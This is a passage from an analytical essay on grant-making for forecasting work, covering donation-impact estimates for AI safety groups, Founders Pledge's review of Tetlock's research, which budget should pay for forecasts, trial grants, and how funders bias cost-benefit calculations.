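| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |

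The baseline with no donation is the most useful part. The AI Futures Project, itself a forecasting organisation, has a 52% chance of getting its work into government with the donation, but would still have a 43% chance without it because other donors may step in. The donation therefore adds nine percentage points. At a bar of 1, the grant is worth making only if official use in two settings does as much good as about $5.1 million of ordinary giving.

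The table doesn't show whether it does. AI Safety Camp comes out far ahead per dollar, but two adopted research outputs may matter much less than 250 parliamentarians. The donor still has to judge how much each outcome is worth, and the pairwise experiments suggest that people are bad at this.

The probabilities are uncertain too. FutureSearch gave the same information on three proposals to Claude Code, an ordinary AI agent. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to verify how AI models were trained, Claude put the chance with no donation at 28% and FutureSearch put it at 11%. This 17-point gap is larger than the 16 points FutureSearch expected a $2.47 million donation to add. Each system caught things the other missed. Claude found that the lab's chief executive sits on an EU advisory panel, but it accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters.

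FutureSearch says it is confident because its system does well on thousands of other questions. Those questions don't test its predictions of how results would differ between donation levels, since each proposal will receive only one level. A donor could test the method over many similar proposals by funding some at random and comparing the results, though few donors would agree to that. At about a dollar a forecast, the method is a reasonable way to find proposals where money would change little. FutureSearch advises further checks before anyone donates.

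### Founders Pledge and Tetlock's research

In November 2020, Founders Pledge recommended Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting existential risk, but warned that the research would probably fail to find usable tools. Its *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk* explains why it later kept the recommendation. Founders Pledge considered what had changed in the funding opportunity, in the world, and in its own knowledge.

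The team had finished a paper that Founders Pledge helped to pay for. The team had also received grants from other funders, but Tetlock said it could still make good use of more. The British government had started a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar, and an American intelligence official had announced plans for another. Founders Pledge considered whether these platforms made the research less neglected. It concluded that both governments were using Tetlock's earlier methods, so his new work still needed donors and could now reach policymakers more easily.

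The largest change was in Founders Pledge's reasons for the recommendation. It no longer thought the research had to produce accurate long-range forecasts to be valuable. It thought forecasters could estimate what a policy would do within a few months, such as during a pandemic, and philanthropists could use the same methods to estimate the effects of their grants. It kept the recommendation, which it considered risky but potentially very valuable.

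These are sensible questions, and many funders never return to a recommendation. But the post contains no estimate of the value per dollar, the chance of success or the amount the team could absorb, and no comparison with another grant. Even a rough calculation would have helped. If the chance of success were one in ten, a $1 million grant would clear a bar of 1 only if success were worth at least $10 million. At the undecided funder's rate of gain, the resulting forecasts would have to guide about $72 million of spending that would otherwise have been guided less well. A reader could then have asked whether any government or foundation was likely to use the forecasts on that scale.

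Almost every development also counted in the project's favour. Founders Pledge took the team's success in raising money elsewhere as a small positive sign, because there was room for more funding, but it could as easily have meant that the next dollar mattered less. The original reason weakened, and new ones replaced it. That can happen with a good project, but a funder should be wary when its conclusion stays the same while its reasons change. The post's author had previously written about putting forecasting into practice and helped organise a conference on it, which gave him useful knowledge and perhaps some sympathy for the field.

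### Which budget should pay

Since Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, its forecasting grants have had to come from funds with other purposes. A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argued that Rosenberg's defence of forecasting had little substance without its AI examples, so FRI should be funded from an AI safety budget and meet its much higher bar. Rosenberg broadly accepted the comparison. He said that most of FRI's money had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting, and suggested "AI measurement" as a field within AI grantmaking, alongside technical research and governance.

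A separate forecasting budget tends to lower the standard a forecasting grant must meet. If a committee must spend $10 million a year on forecasting, it will fund the best $10 million of proposals it receives, even if the weakest of these would do only half as much good as an AI safety grant that a colleague has turned down.

If the undecided funder's money starts in an AI fund, the forecast is valuable only because it sometimes moves that money to global health. The AI fund's manager has no reason to pay for that and may see it as a loss. Whoever divides the money between causes should therefore pay for forecasts that compare causes. The AI fund should pay for forecasts that help it choose among AI grants, such as FRI's work on which safeguards reduce the risk from AI-assisted biological weapons.

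With an AI budget, a funder would also miss uses of forecasting that nobody has looked for. Another commenter asked how much time the leaders of charities outside AI had spent trying to think of forecasts that would change their decisions. If they have spent almost none, there may be cheap opportunities outside AI, but if they have tried hard and failed, forecasting may be of little use there. A funder could find out by paying a few of those leaders to spend a day on the problem.

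Rosenberg, in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, also argues that since donors and governments are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on getting clearer views. This supports funding some forecasting, but it does little to show whether the field should get the next $3 million, because the field already gets a fraction of that money and Rosenberg doesn't say what the right fraction is.

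### Room for more funding and trial grants

A good organisation may not need more money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) used his experience recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund to rate organisations separately on his confidence in them and on their need for funding. He had high confidence in the AI Futures Project but listed its funding need as "None Right Now". By July 2026 the project was seeking $456,000, so a donor should ask for a current figure.

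*Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, a reply to Abramovitch, makes a similar distinction for the whole field. It argues that betting markets are valuable, for example in helping a political party decide which close races to fund. But it broadly agrees with Abramovitch about additional money, because traders already pay for those markets.

The size of the request also matters. Suppose $1 million of the $3 million pays for the main forecasts and provides $2.5 million of the undecided funder's benefit, and the other $2 million provides the remaining $1 million. The whole request clears the bar, but the funder should pay only for the main forecasts because the other $2 million doesn't clear it.

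Zvi warns against taking this reasoning too far. If donors fund only what would otherwise collapse, organisations have an incentive to put their best work at risk and leave their weaker projects secure. He would rather give trusted groups some slack and reward past successes. His point about incentives is right, and a funder can act on it by paying for a reserve of several months' costs. Past success is harder to reward when outsiders can't see it, as with much of FRI's advice to companies.

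A funder whose main doubt is whether anyone will use the forecasts may do best to pay for a small trial first. Suppose the undecided funder thinks the forecasts are equally likely to change 2% or 18% of decisions, which gives the same average of 10%. If it funds the organisation at once, it expects a net gain of about $470,000. Instead, it could spend $300,000 on a one-year trial that follows 20 decisions, and pay the $3 million only if the forecasts change at least two of them. The organisation would pass about 90% of the time if the true rate were 18%, and about 6% of the time if it were 2%. With the trial, the funder expects a net gain of about $870,000, after subtracting the cost of the trial and of the extra year's delay.

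The hurried funder should skip the trial. Even at 18% use and with no extra delay, the forecasts would be worth only $2.4 million to it, so no result would lead it to pay for them.

The trial should serve only a few clients but do high-quality work for them, because a weak forecast may fail to change a grant that a strong one would have changed. The funder also needs to write down what result would count as a success before the trial begins, since critics and supporters of forecasting can both change the standard afterwards. A commenter on *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?* asked which metric, threshold or example would show enough impact to justify the money.

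AI safety has an encouraging example of a small early grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four people, including Abramovitch, gave $143,000 through its programme in 2023 to start the research group Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund was raising money when it published this account, and it has made 331 grants, so a donor should ask about the others too. In *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, FutureSearch expected further small grants to have a heavily diluted effect because Timaeus's researchers now had so much institutional money. This helps explain the gain of only three points in the table.

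### How a comparison goes wrong

People can easily get the verdict they want from a calculation like the undecided funder's. An enthusiast who assumes that the forecasts are right 75% of the time, that 15% of decisions use them and that 60% of the information is new would raise the value from $3.5 million to $7.8 million. A sceptic who assumes 65%, 7% and 40% would get $1.5 million. None of these assumptions would look unreasonable on its own in a grant proposal, but the results differ fivefold and fall on opposite sides of the $3 million price.

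Reporting a value of $3,467,000 without this range implies more precision than the estimate has. To avoid choosing inputs to suit the answer, a funder can have one person set the inputs and give reasons for them before another person multiplies them. If someone then wants to revise an input because the result looks wrong, they should explain what they have learned about that input, and look just as hard for errors whose correction would move the result the other way.

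People also often judge the two grants by different standards. Sentinel's own estimate of its effect would look excellent next to an outsider's cautious estimate of an AI safety group's, but much of the difference might come from who did the estimating. One person who has worked for neither organisation should estimate the effect of the next dollar given to each, over the same number of years.
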